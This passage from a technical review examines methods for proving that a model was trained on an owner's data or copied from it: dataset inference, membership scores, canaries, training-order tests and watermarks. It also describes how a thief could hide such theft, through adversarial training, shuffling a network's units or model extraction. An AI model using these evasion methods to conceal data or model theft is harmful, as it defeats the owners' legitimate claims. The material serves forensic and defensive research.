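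This conclusion goes well beyond the theorem. The proof treats both trained networks as small random perturbations of a common third network, with the size of the perturbations chosen so that the margins agree to within ε. It therefore assumes much of the similarity it is supposed to establish. Networks trained from separate random starting points usually have very different weights. The "one half" is the probability that the perturbations stay small, and has no direct connection to the share of honest models that the test flags.

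Another mismatch is that the theorem compares two models, while dataset inference compares private with public images on a single model. Suppose the two networks' average margins agree to within ε on both groups of images. The competitor trained on neither group, so if both are random samples from the same source, its expected gap in average margin between them is zero. The gap on the owner's network can then be at most 2ε. If ε is tiny, the private data have left hardly any trace even in the model that trained on them, and the test will mostly miss thefts. The theorem supports the idea that models trained on similar data behave alike, but it doesn't establish a false-positive rate.

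### Where the false positives may come from

By the same reasoning, a model that trained on neither the private nor the public CIFAR images should respond to both groups similarly, unless they differ in some other way. Szyller and colleagues took the private images from the official training set and the public images from the official test set. If the training images were slightly easier to classify, any good CIFAR-10 model would place them farther from its decision boundary, and revealing more of them would make the difference clearer. A difference in how the code prepares the two groups would have the same effect.

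This explanation is plausible but untested. The owner could easily test it by setting aside part of the randomly chosen half before training and using that part as the public images. If the false positives disappeared, the problem would be the held-out set rather than dataset inference itself.

Dziedzic and colleagues found a mismatch between SVHN's official training and test sets. This gives some indirect support, because it shows that an official test set is not always a fair held-out set.

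SVHN also shows that the test does not flag every honest competitor. In the partial-theft experiment of Maini and colleagues, the competitor that used none of the owner's data had trained only on SVHN's separate "extra" images, which made it a better control than the one on CIFAR-10. The test did not flag it, and its p-value rose as the owner revealed more images. But the mismatch between SVHN's training and test images could have helped this competitor. If the test images are easier, they look farther from the decision boundaries on every model, which hides evidence of theft as well as preventing false accusations.

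### Attempts to prevent false accusations

Szyller and colleagues tried two changes to the regressor on CIFAR-10. They first suspected that it had overfitted to the public images, so they added an equal number of the competitor's images to its training data. The competitor's p-value became 10⁻¹¹, which is even worse. They then tried a larger regressor, with four layers instead of two, and the p-value was 10⁻⁷. If the two groups of images differ, neither failure is surprising, because a better regressor doesn't make the groups alike.

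The three original authors gave Szyller and colleagues feedback on the critique but do not appear to have published a reply. One of them, Nicolas Papernot, co-wrote the encoder paper by Dziedzic and colleagues, which came out a month before the critique. That paper acknowledges that the test may classify an independent encoder as stolen. The independent encoders in its experiments were all trained on different datasets from the owner's, so the results did not show what happens when an honest competitor has similar data.

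Szyller and colleagues suggested using shadow models to reduce false positives, and Xie and colleagues later did this for contrastive encoders with a single shadow encoder. They measure the gap between the owner's images and held-out images on both the suspect and the shadow, then test whether the suspect's gap is larger. If the owner's images are merely easier, the shadow should have some of the same gap, so the comparison removes at least part of the error.

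Xie and colleagues tested the method on the hard case, in which the innocent encoders were trained on the other random half of CIFAR-10 or of the ten-class ImageNet subset. It classified every innocent and guilty encoder correctly. A shadow encoder isn't enough by itself, though. When they adapted EncoderMI, an older membership-inference method, to use one, it cleared only 20% of the innocent CIFAR-10 encoders. Their follow-up for masked models doesn't test the hard case, because they define an innocent model as one trained on an unrelated dataset.

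The encoder method relies on contrastive training, so it can't be applied directly to an ordinary classifier. But a classifier's owner could make the same comparison by training some independent models on similar data and measuring their score gaps. In the CIFAR-10 table, the honest competitor's gap is 70% as large as the gap for the owner's model, so most of the latter doesn't come from training on the private images. On CIFAR-100, the competitor's gap is only 18% as large. A suspect's gap well above those of several independent models would be much better evidence than a small p-value alone.

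Li and colleagues use a planted mark instead of natural traces. The owner repaints some of the training images in a different style, such as that of an oil painting, keeps their labels, and later checks whether the suspect model learned this style. An honest competitor's model would not be expected to have learned it, even from similar photographs. Because the mark has to be planted before training, the method can't help an owner whose model is already on sale. Their version also needs white-box access.

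### Hiding a stolen dataset

Adversarial training, a standard defence, trains a model on deliberately altered images so that small changes no longer cause it to misclassify them. It also changes the distances that dataset inference measures. Szyller and colleagues tested it in the setting they considered hardest for a thief, where the thief had the owner's entire training set and used the same network design.

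The test did not identify the adversarially trained models as stolen. With 10 private images, the score gap was 0.12 on CIFAR-10 and 0.11 on CIFAR-100, compared with about 1.6 for the owner's models. The p-values were 0.15 and 0.43, both inconclusive. Adversarial training lowered the stolen models' accuracy from 92% to 86% on CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 60% on CIFAR-100. These losses are substantial for a commercial product, but Szyller and colleagues cite newer training methods that reduce accuracy less.

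They then gave the owner a stronger version of Blind Walk, which could add noise for up to 200 steps instead of 50. The p-values did not improve consistently, staying between 0.08 and 0.16 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.39 and 0.50 on CIFAR-100.

Revealing more private images might eventually make a gap of 0.12 significant. But the honest competitor had a gap of 1.14 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 on CIFAR-100. The two experiments used different amounts of training data, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the order is clearly wrong, because the honest model has a larger gap than the stolen one. A threshold low enough to flag the stolen model would also flag the competitor.

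Szyller and colleagues tested this evasion only for stolen data, though they expect it to work for model extraction too. They point out that a thief with an exact copy of the model may lack the data needed to retrain it this way, so their result does not apply to directly copied weights.

Other kinds of training are less effective at hiding the use of disputed data. Differential privacy limits how much any single example can influence a model, usually by adding noise during training. Maini and colleagues predicted that differential privacy strong enough to protect individual examples would not defeat dataset inference, because the test pools many examples. Xie and colleagues later trained four contrastive encoders on the disputed images with very weak differential privacy, and their method still detected all four, with p-values of 0.01 or lower. It also detected an ImageNet encoder after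 200 epochs of fine-tuning as part of a CIFAR classifier. For that experiment they increased a setting that enlarges the measured gap, and they reported results only for models trained on the disputed data, so the false-positive rate at this setting is unknown.

### The cost of revealing private images

The 2021 paper presented the small number of revealed images as one of the method's main advantages. The linear formula suggests that a few dozen images may be far too few, while the CIFAR experiments suggest that revealing more can strengthen a false accusation. An owner could therefore reveal a lot of private data, possibly to an innocent competitor, and still not have a reliable answer.

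Szyller and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle in health care and insurance, where data-protection law restricts disclosure. One technical remedy is oblivious inference, a set of cryptographic methods that let a model process an input without its operator seeing the input. This requires the accused party, who operates the model, to install the necessary software. A neutral arbitrator avoids that problem, but the owner first has to persuade a court or the competitor to agree.

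Szyller and colleagues did not examine the white-box test that an arbitrator could run. They expect most owners to start with the black-box test, to decide whether a lawsuit is worth the expense. Even if the white-box test proved more reliable, a false positive from the black-box test could still lead the owner into a costly lawsuit against an innocent company.

### When two honest firms have similar data

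A secret dataset can have the same distribution as another dataset even if the two share no records. Szyller and colleagues give the example of two firms that buy synthetic financial data from the same vendor, which generates a separate set for each client from the same distribution. Two firms working independently in the same narrow field could also end up with similar datasets, as could two hospitals that photograph the same skin conditions with the same type of camera.

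Before relying on a positive result, an owner should therefore check where a competitor could have got similar data. As with encoders, the owner should also set aside a random held-out set before training and keep it out of the regressor's training data. If the private and held-out images come from different years, clinics or vendors, a model that was not stolen may respond differently to the two sets. A random split removes this source of error whatever data the competitor has, but it does not help detect a thief who has used adversarial training.

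## Dataset inference on language models

With a language model, the tester measures loss, because the model has no small set of classes and so no decision boundary to measure distance from. But training on a single text lowers the model's loss on that text only very slightly, since a large model often trains on each text only once among trillions of tokens. A plain sentence the model never trained on can also have a lower loss than a difficult one it did. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) therefore pooled up to 1,000 texts and combined many ways of scoring each one.

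### From 52 scores to one p-value

The owner supplies two collections of text, a suspect set and a held-out set. The suspect set contains texts the owner believes the suspect model trained on. The held-out set must come from the same source, and the suspect model's maker must never have had access to it. In the paper's example, an author offers the published version of a book as the suspect set and unpublished drafts as the held-out set. The test requires grey-box access because it uses the suspect model's loss. Maini and colleagues expect a trusted arbiter to run it.

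The arbiter splits each collection at random into halves A and B and computes 52 membership scores for every text. Many of them are variations on a few ideas:

- the loss on the whole text
- the average over only the least probable tokens, a score called Min-K% Prob, which stops predictable phrases from hiding the signal
- the loss on the text compared with the loss on an altered copy, for example one with synonyms or typing errors, since a model should favour the version it trained on
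- the loss compared with that of a reference model that has not trained on the text
- the loss compared with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text, which corrects for repetitive writing

None of these scores works on every kind of text. The score based on replacing words with synonyms separated training texts from unseen ones well for philosophy papers, but did worse than guessing for medical abstracts. The arbiter therefore uses the A halves to train a linear model, which is a weighted sum of the 52 scores. The model is trained to output 0 for suspect texts and 1 for held-out texts, so the scores that best separate the two for this kind of text get the largest weights.

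The arbiter then applies the fitted weights to the B halves and runs a one-sided t-test, as in the image version, to see whether the suspect texts have a lower average. The arbiter needs fresh texts for this test because a model with 52 weights can find some difference between any two sets of texts. A chance difference in the A halves is unlikely to recur in the B halves.

Maini and colleagues tested the method on Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public collection of texts called the Pile. The Pile has official training and validation sets, so the researchers knew which texts the models had trained on. With 1,000 texts from each set, the p-values for training data were below 0.1 in all 20 parts of the Pile, and often below 10⁻³⁰. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the parts. The evidence was stronger for larger models and weaker for models trained on data with duplicates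 removed.

As a control, the researchers compared two halves of the validation texts, which the models had not trained on. The paper's main text reports p-values above 0.5 for every control, but the caption of the figure that plots them gives only "higher than 0.1".

### How lenient is a threshold of 0.1?

Taken at face value, the threshold is very lenient for an accusation of theft. It would flag one in ten innocent models, and an innocent model tested on 20 separate collections would have an 88% chance of at least one false alarm.

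The real test is stricter than that, because each reported p-value combines ten t-tests on different random splits of the same texts:

combined p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

If all ten tests give the same p-value, that p-value has to be about 0.01 for the combined value to fall below 0.1. So if the suspect and held-out sets come from the same source, the false-positive rate should be closer to 1% than 10%.

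The same formula makes the controls look better than they are. Ten borderline p-values of 0.07 combine to 0.52. The controls also used only 500 texts per set, which made a spurious difference harder to detect. The choice of threshold doesn't matter for an owner whose combined p-value is 10⁻³⁰, but an owner with 0.08 has a weak case.

### The held-out set decides the result

No threshold helps if the two collections differ in some way besides whether the model trained on them. Maini and colleagues demonstrated this with WikiMIA, a benchmark on which earlier researchers had tested Min-K% Prob. Its "training" texts are Wikipedia articles from before 2023, and its "unseen" texts are newer articles. Min-K% Prob had an AUC of about 0.7 on this benchmark, meaning it ranked a random training text above a random unseen one about 70% of the time, where guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was close to 0.5 on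 training and validation texts from the Pile's Wikipedia section, which have no such difference in age.

The researchers then replaced the older WikiMIA articles with Wikipedia texts from the Pile's validation set. Pythia had not been trained on these texts or on the newer articles, yet the AUC was still 0.7. Min-K% Prob had misidentified the validation texts as training data because the comparison texts were newer and covered subjects less well represented in Pythia's training data.

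Shuffling the documents before dividing them removes the difference in age, but may not prevent false positives. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, shuffled 1,400 posts by a single blogger and fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 450 of them. They then ran the 2024 method on posts that the model had not trained on, using other unseen posts as the held-out set. The method gave false positives, with a p-value of 0.002 when they took five passages from each post and below 0.001 when they took ten or more.

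Zhao and colleagues attribute the errors to differences in topic between posts. The differences were slight, as a classifier that used only the text could barely tell the two groups apart (AUC 0.52 to 0.59). The t-test probably added to the errors because it treats every passage as an independent observation, although passages from one post share a subject and vocabulary. If passages from the same post also end up in both the A and B halves, the linear model can learn the post's topic in one half and recognize it in the other. An owner can reduce both problems by keeping each document in one half and testing only one passage per document.

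### Synthetic held-out text

Many owners have no held-out set, so Zhao and colleagues tried to generate one. They first asked GPT-4 to paraphrase the owner's texts. This failed because a classifier could tell the paraphrases from the originals almost perfectly (AUC 0.99), partly from words such as "remarkable" and "moreover", which were far more common in the paraphrases.

A second approach worked better. They cut the owner's texts into passages of at most 64 tokens and fine-tuned an open model, Llama 3 8B, on some of them. They then gave the model the opening of each remaining passage and had it generate a new ending. The real endings became the suspect set and the generated endings the held-out set. The classifier's AUC fell to 0.52.

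Even a difference this small can cause false positives, so the method also includes a correction. One classifier learns to separate real from generated endings using only the text, and a second uses both the text and the suspect model's membership scores. If the suspect model did not train on the real endings, adding its scores should not improve classification. A t-test on 1,000 pairs of endings checks whether the second classifier does better than the first.

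With this correction, the blog experiment gave the right result for both sets, with a p-value of 0.01 for posts in the training data and 0.13 for the others. Zhao and colleagues also tested 16 parts of the Pile on a Pythia model with a billion weights. The p-values were 0.04 or lower for all 16 sets of training texts, and none was below the threshold of 0.05 for the 16 unseen sets.

The margin was narrow, however, because four of the unseen sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09 and would have been false positives at the 2024 threshold. The paper nevertheless describes the p-values of all the unseen sets as above 0.1. Seven other unseen sets had p-values of 0.97 or more. Exact p-values for unseen texts would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so these p-values are better read as scores than as probabilities.

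### Comparing answers with reference models

Commercial services often return only text, without the probabilities that these tests need. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*, developed a test that uses only a model's text answers. It works on the collections of questions and example answers that developers use for fine-tuning.

They started from the observation that fine-tuning leads a model to repeat some of the answers it trained on. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Dolly, a public collection of about 15,000 instructions and responses. Afterwards, 869 of its 2,136 answers to classification questions were nearly identical to those in the collection. But 168 had been nearly identical before the fine-tuning too, because some questions have an obvious answer. The tester therefore has to know how many matches to expect from a model that was not trained on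 the collection.

Zhou and colleagues take five open models that did not train on the disputed collection and fine-tune a copy of each on it. They keep only the questions for which fine-tuning brings all five models' answers much closer to the collection's answers. They then put these questions to the suspect model. A question counts as evidence of training only if the suspect's answer is clearly closer to the fine-tuned model's answer than to the original's in all five pairs. If more than half of the questions count, they conclude that the suspect trained on the collection.

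The test correctly classified all 160 suspect models. For each of four collections, 20 models had trained on it and 20 hadn't. In a harder experiment, the researchers split each collection in half and trained models only on the half not in dispute. The test wrongly flagged 5 of 100 models. Adding more reference models reduced the errors to two, but often left fewer than 50 usable questions, so a few changed answers could reverse the result.

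Neither rewording the suspect's answers with GPT-4o nor changing how randomly the suspect chose its words hid the training. Training on only half of the collection was more effective at evading the test, which then missed 3 of 10 models on each of two collections. This approach needs no held-out set, but a majority vote gives no p-value, so the owner has to rely on error rates from experiments with other models.

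### An audit of the repaired tests

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, checked how well such tests work under conditions their inventors had not tried. They ran the 2024 method, the synthetic-text method and CoDeC on 25 models with up to 27 billion weights. CoDeC adds another example from the disputed collection to the prompt and measures whether the model becomes less confident. An extra example usually raises confidence on text the model wasn't trained on, so a drop suggests that the model was trained on the collection.

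Only 201 of the 335 results were correct. The table breaks them down by method, counting CoDeC's inconclusive results as failures.

| Models and data | 2024 method | Synthetic held-out text | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, four parts of the Pile | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| OLMo 2, three benchmarks | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
| Medical models | 18 of 28 | not tested | 11 of 28 |
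| Polish models | 47 of 66 | not tested | 35 of 66 |
| Total | 105 of 144 | 25 of 47 | 71 of 144 |

The clearest example of the 2024 method's false positives is on OLMo 2, an open model whose developers disclosed its training data. The data included the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but not those of two other benchmarks, MMLU and DROP. Zarzecki and colleagues used each benchmark's official test questions as the held-out set. The method flagged the training questions of all three benchmarks on all three sizes of the model. Its correct results on GSM8K are therefore weak evidence that it works, since it also flagged questions that were not in the training data. The false positives probably occurred because the official training and test questions differ in style or difficulty. A similar difference may also explain the false positives on CIFAR-10.

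The synthetic-text method had the best score on OLMo 2 only because it flagged almost nothing. It detected the GSM8K training questions on one of the three models. Its main problem was that 2,000 documents from each part of the Pile were too few for a good text generator, and a classifier could separate real from synthetic endings with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90. When the auditors used the much better endings that Zhao and colleagues had released, the score on the Pile rose from 12 to 23 of 32. With these endings, the method produced no false positives but missed 9 of the 16 cases in which the model had trained on the texts.

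The audit may be slightly unfair to the 2024 method, because it used four kinds of membership score instead of the full 52. All four of the method's errors on the Pile were failures to detect training on web pages. Maini and colleagues had found that detecting this requires the scores based on altered copies, which the audit left out. But more scores would not have fixed the false positives on MMLU and DROP.

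### Can membership inference prove training at all?

Zhang and colleagues argue that these failures are more than a matter of careless experiments. Their argument has four premises:

1. To convince a judge, the owner must show that the test rarely accuses a model that did not train on the data.
2. The relevant false-positive rate is the one for this developer's model, trained in the same way but without the owner's data.
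3. Nobody outside the company can train such models, because the rest of the data and the exact procedure are secret and the cost is prohibitive.
4. The available substitutes measure something else.

They conclude that the owner cannot put a reliable limit on the chance of a false accusation. The first three premises are hard to dispute for a large commercial model, so the argument depends on the fourth.

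One substitute is to estimate the test's false-positive rate on other texts that the model can't have read. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which this fails. Suppose that a model not trained on the disputed text has a loss on it of 0 in half of all training runs and 1 in the other half, while its loss on every other unseen text is always 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 then has a false-positive rate of 50% for the disputed text, but checking it on the other texts would give an estimate of zero.

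Another option is to compare texts published just before the model's cut-off date, when the developer stopped collecting data, with texts published just after it. This removes most of the difference in age, but an owner can test only texts published within a few weeks of the cut-off. The official date may also be wrong. And if the developer last collected the owner's texts a year before the cut-off, the model won't have trained on any of the texts being tested.

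The third substitute is the held-out draft from the 2024 method. A final version is usually more polished than a draft, so the two are not equally predictable. Publication also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still predict the real books better than copies with the other name, because Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter.

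This last objection is strong for novels and newspapers, but much weaker when the owner's data were never published, because nobody else could have quoted or discussed them. If the owner also chose the held-out documents at random before training, that choice provides the required randomness. The owner can randomly reassign whole documents to the two groups thousands of times and count how often the difference in loss is at least as large as the real one. Zhang and colleagues accept that a held-out comparison can be sound if the owner chooses the data suitably, but they rule out assembling a comparison set after the dispute has begun.

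### Canaries, watermarks and extraction

For data that will become public, Zhang and colleagues recommend three other kinds of proof. The simplest is a canary, a random string that the owner plants in the data before releasing it. The scaled-down example with 1,000 possible numbers worked this way. If the owner draws one string from N candidates and flags any model that ranks it among its k most probable, then

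false-positive rate ≤ k/N

As in that example, the limit holds because the owner's draw was independent of any innocent model. The calculation doesn't use the developer's data or methods, which gets around the third premise.

The draw must be truly random, and the string must not influence what other people write. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding it in a web page's code, where web crawlers will collect it but readers won't see it. The formula limits only false accusations, so the test can still miss a model trained on the string. A developer who strips out hidden code before training will also remove the canary, and a string that the model is trained on only once may leave too weak a trace to detect.

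Watermarked text, in which a secret key biases the choice of words, works on the same principle, with the key as the random draw.

The third kind of proof is to make the model reproduce a long passage of the data, which a judge can understand without any statistics. The false-positive rate is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" proves nothing, because there is only one sensible continuation. If a short prompt produces 50 tokens of distinctive prose, coincidence is practically impossible. The formula is only a rough approximation because it assumes that all the continuations are about equally likely. The method also finds only passages that the model has memorised almost word for word.

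### The order of the training data

An owner who planted nothing may still be able to use the random order of the training texts as evidence. Developers normally shuffle these texts, and models tend to assign slightly higher probabilities to texts from late in training than they would had those texts come earlier. Kuditipudi and colleagues test whether the suspect model's probabilities for the texts correlate with the order in which the owner trained on them.

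Their null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the owner's training run. If so, the owner's shuffle has no connection with the suspect, and there should be no correlation between a text's position and its probability, whatever the texts contain. The owner takes a random sample of the training texts and records each one's position tᵢ. For each text xᵢ, the owner computes

sᵢ = log(probability under the suspect) − log(probability under a reference model)

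The reference model is a model the owner knows is independent. Subtracting its value removes much of the variation caused by some texts being easier to predict than others. The test statistic is Spearman's correlation, which compares the ranking of the texts by sᵢ with their ranking by tᵢ. The p-value is the share of random reorderings that give a correlation at least as high.

The correlations are very small, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of data. Kuditipudi and colleagues used 100,000 passages of 64 tokens for Pythia models and at least a million for OLMo models. They tested more than 40 models that other developers had fine-tuned or otherwise derived from these two families. The p-values were 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. The test largely failed to detect three small models, but training by their developers had also made these models much worse at predicting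 the original texts. Six unrelated models had p-values above 0.1.

The result depends heavily on the choice of reference model. With 20 million tokens from one Pythia model, the p-value was 0.21 without a reference, 0.008 with Llama 3 and 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with a sister model that had trained on nearly the same data. An owner may need to train such a sister model for the test. Long further training also weakens the trace. After another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, the test still gave a p-value below 10⁻⁴ for an OLMo model, but it needed 256 million tokens to do so.

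If the suspect model returns only text, the owner can give it the beginning of a training passage and check whether the next token matches the passage. A test of an OLMo model with three million passages and one answer for each gave a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. For a service that returns probabilities, Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that a 64-million-token test would cost about $180 at May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini.

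Sometimes the owner can't query the suspect model and has only text that it produced. One version of the test counts short phrases that the text shares with early and late training data. For an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.025 with 1.3 million tokens and 0.0003 with 19 million. Another version repeats the last part of the owner's training run several times with the data in different orders, then checks whether the original model gives the text an unusually high probability. With only 640 tokens, this version reached a median p-value of 0.0014 for a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, but in a quarter of the trials the p-value was 0.06 or higher.

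The order test needs no held-out set, so the owner can show all the evidence to a court and use it again. However, it supports a different claim from dataset inference. The test will not detect a thief who trains a new model on the stolen data in a new order.

### Students that saw only the teacher's answers

The order experiments did not include any distilled students. A student depends on its teacher's training run, so in principle a trace of the training order could reach it. But the trace is already faint in the owner's own model, where correlations are usually below 0.1, and it is likely to be fainter in a student trained only on that model's text.

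Few experiments have tested whether membership signals survive distillation, and their results are mixed. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) found that distillation gives only limited protection to the teacher's training data. Its attacks could succeed without querying the student on any of the teacher's training examples, by using other inputs on which those examples had strongly influenced the teacher's predictions. The attacks worked best when the student's and teacher's data were similar. *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (Cui, Zhang and Pei, 2025) found that attacks had similar overall accuracy on teacher and student language models. If the attacks barely beat guessing on both, this similarity is weak evidence about whether theft can be detected.

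Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, measured how much of a teacher's training data a student model can reproduce. They fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million web passages, had it continue the first 50 tokens of each, and trained a smaller student on the results. The student could reproduce the next 50 tokens of the original for 0.07% of the passages, compared with 0.33% for the teacher and 0.17% for a model of the student's size trained directly on the passages. The teacher and student had both memorised only 50 passages that the directly trained model had not.

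So an owner would struggle to extract private text from such a student. Dataset inference doesn't need exact recall, only a slightly lower loss over thousands of texts. That difference might survive distillation, but Borkar and colleagues did not test for it. Each of their student's training texts also began with 50 real tokens from the teacher's data, an advantage that a thief's student might lack.

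The loss on the owner's texts may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) studied a form of distillation in which the student generates its own answers and the teacher, which is given extra records, supplies probabilities for each token. They could identify some of those records from newly generated student text, even when the loss on fixed reference answers showed little. Their method needs matched reference models trained without the records, and it identifies records given to the teacher during distillation, not the teacher's original training data.

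None of these experiments both applies a pooled test to a language-model student trained only on answers to unrelated questions and measures how often the test wrongly flags independent students. Dataset inference detected extracted copies of small image classifiers, but there is no comparable result for language models.

The owner has a better chance if they treat the teacher's answers as the disputed dataset. Two of the four collections that Zhou and colleagues used, Alpaca and SlimOrca, consist of answers from OpenAI's models, and their test identified all 40 models trained on them. An owner who kept the answers sent to a suspicious customer could run the same test on those. A positive result on a public collection such as Alpaca would not show who had collected the answers, because anyone could have downloaded them.

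## Watermarks placed in the model itself

Most of the tests described so far look for traces that ordinary training leaves behind, and the owner often can't tell how strong a trace an independent model would show. An owner can instead plant a randomly chosen mark and calculate how often an independent model would show it by chance. The owner can write the mark into the weights or train the model to give secret answers to certain inputs. Both kinds of mark usually survive when a thief copies the model directly. Early versions mostly disappeared when a thief used model extraction, and much of the later research tries to prevent this.

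### A bit string in the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, hid a string of bits in one layer of an image classifier. The layer consists of filters, which are small grids of weights that the network slides across the image. Averaging the filters gives a single list of numbers, w, which had 576 entries in the main experiment. The owner also draws a secret key X, a table of random numbers with one row for each bit. To read bit j, the owner multiplies each entry of w by the matching entry in row j and adds up the results:

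bit j = 1 if Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ ≥ 0, otherwise 0

In an unmarked model, each sum is as likely to be negative as positive. To make the sums spell out the chosen string, the owner adds a penalty during training:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × embedding loss

The embedding loss is high when a sum has the wrong sign and close to zero when every sum has the right sign and a large magnitude. The parameter λ, which was 0.01 in the experiments, controls how much the mark counts relative to the task. A large network can perform about equally well with many different sets of weights, so training can usually find one that also carries the mark.

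A network trained on CIFAR-10 with a 256-bit mark misclassified 7.97% of the test images, compared with 8.04% for an unmarked one. Adding the mark while fine-tuning a trained model also had almost no effect on the error rate. But when Uchida and colleagues changed the trained weights directly, without also training on the task, they could write all the bits correctly only by letting the error rate rise to 10.57%. The number of bits a layer can hold is also limited. Writing 2,048 bits into a layer with 1,152 averaged weights raised the error rate to 8.93%.

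The mark gives very strong evidence. Because the owner draws each row of the key independently, each bit read from an independent model matches with probability 1/2, whatever the model's weights are, and all 256 match with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. This holds only if the owner fixed the key before seeing the suspect model, since anyone can search for a key that extracts a chosen string from a given set of weights.

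Fine-tuning on the same or a different collection of pictures changed none of the 256 bits. Pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero to save memory, changed none when it removed 65% of the layer's weights and two when it removed 80%. Writing a second mark with another key did more damage, flipping 30.9% of the original bits in the earliest of three layers tested but only 0.4% in the last and largest. Even in the worst case, about 177 bits still matched, and an independent model would match that many with a probability of only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The owner would therefore still have strong evidence of copying, even though the exact string was lost.

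The owner needs white-box access to read the mark. A thief can disrupt the reading by shuffling the model's internal units, which also disrupts one of the weight tests of Zhu and colleagues. Averaging the filters makes their order irrelevant, but shuffling the previous layer changes the order of this layer's inputs. The owner would then have to match the suspect model's weights to the original's before reading the bits. In their work on false claims, Liu and colleagues exclude weight-encoded marks from their comparison because earlier research had found them easy to defeat. Model extraction removes such a mark completely, since the thief trains new weights that have no connection with the key.

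### Trigger sets and their arithmetic

An owner can check a model for a trigger set with only black-box access. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) collected 100 abstract images and assigned each a random class, so a pattern of coloured shapes might be labelled "automobile". They added two triggers to every batch of 100 training images. The marked models gave the assigned class for all 100 triggers. Their accuracy on ordinary images was 93.8% for CIFAR-10 and 73.7% for CIFAR-100, compared with 93.4% and 74.0% for unmarked models.

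Jialong Zhang and colleagues published another scheme the same year. Liu and colleagues describe its triggers as pictures from one class with a secret pattern laid over them, or pictures from a domain unrelated to the model's task.

Suppose an owner has 100 triggers for a model with ten classes, and a suspect model gives the planted answer for 30 of them. An independent model matches each trigger with a probability of 0.1, so the owner would expect about 10 matches by chance, with a standard deviation of 3. The binomial formula gives the probability of 30 or more:

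p = Σₖ₌₃₀¹⁰⁰ C(100, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁸

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k triggers out of 100. A thief who erases 70% of the mark therefore still leaves overwhelming evidence. With only 20 matches, the p-value is 0.002, which is weak evidence if the owner has tested many suspects. Chance matches are rarer when there are more classes. Adi and colleagues' unmarked models matched 7 of the 100 triggers on CIFAR-10, 1 on CIFAR-100 and none on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

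The formula assumes that the matches are independent of one another, which is true if the owner drew each label separately and uniformly from the ten classes. Even a model that labels every abstract image "frog" would then match each trigger with a probability of 0.1, independently of the others. As with the random numbers planted in documents, the randomness comes from the owner's draw and doesn't depend on how the suspect model behaves. Adi and colleagues instead justify the formula by assuming that an unmarked model gives random answers to meaningless images, which real models don't always do.

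The calculation fails when all the triggers share one pattern and one planted class. An independent model that happens to associate the pattern with that class will match most of them, so 100 triggers may provide little more evidence than one. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the matches on any two triggers raises the standard deviation of the total from 3 to about 10. Thirty matches are then only two standard deviations above the expected number. With triggers of this kind, the owner has to measure the false-positive rate on real independent models.

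An owner can also use a trigger set only a limited number of times. Anyone who sees the triggers can train the model to answer them differently, so Adi and colleagues suggested planting several sets and revealing a different one in each dispute. The owner can plant only as many sets as the model can hold without losing accuracy. Adi and colleagues also sketched a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing about the remaining triggers, but they had no efficient version.

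### Why copying keeps the mark and extraction loses it

A direct copy of the weights gives exactly the same answers to the triggers as the original. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, and nothing in the thief's new pictures specifically trains the model to change its answers to a few strange images. The mark survived four kinds of fine-tuning almost intact when Adi and colleagues planted the triggers from the start of training. When they instead added the triggers to a finished model, retraining all the layers with a new output layer removed much of the mark.

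The mark weakened when the researchers fine-tuned the model for a different task. When they moved the model from CIFAR-10 to STL-10, a related image dataset, 72 of the 100 triggers still worked. When they moved it from ImageNet to CIFAR-10, 24 did, far more than chance with 1,000 classes. Because the new task has different classes, they put the original output layer back on the model before testing the triggers. An owner could do that only with access to the thief's weights.

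Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, use a network small enough to write out to show why model extraction loses the mark. It takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1. The owner also trains it to answer "yes" whenever x₂ = −1, a value that never occurs in ordinary use. A thief who queries it with ordinary inputs gets a copy that answers "yes" when

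0.96x₁ + 1.08x₂ > 1

for inputs between 0 and 1. This is nearly the same rule. But the units that process x₂ output zero for negative values, so at x₂ = −1 the left side is at most 0.96, and the copy always answers "no". One of the original's units takes part in both the ordinary task and the mark, but the thief's queries reveal only how it behaves on ordinary inputs.

In larger networks, the mark and the task tend to use different units. Jia and colleagues trained a network with 32 hidden units to read handwritten digits and watermarked it using images with a small white square in the corner. Those images mostly activated a separate, smaller group of units. This separation helps the owner preserve accuracy, but it also lets a thief copy the model's ability to do the task without copying the mark. In six extraction tests, ordinary triggers worked on stolen copies only 0.3% to 9% more often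 than on unmarked models.

### Entangled watermarks

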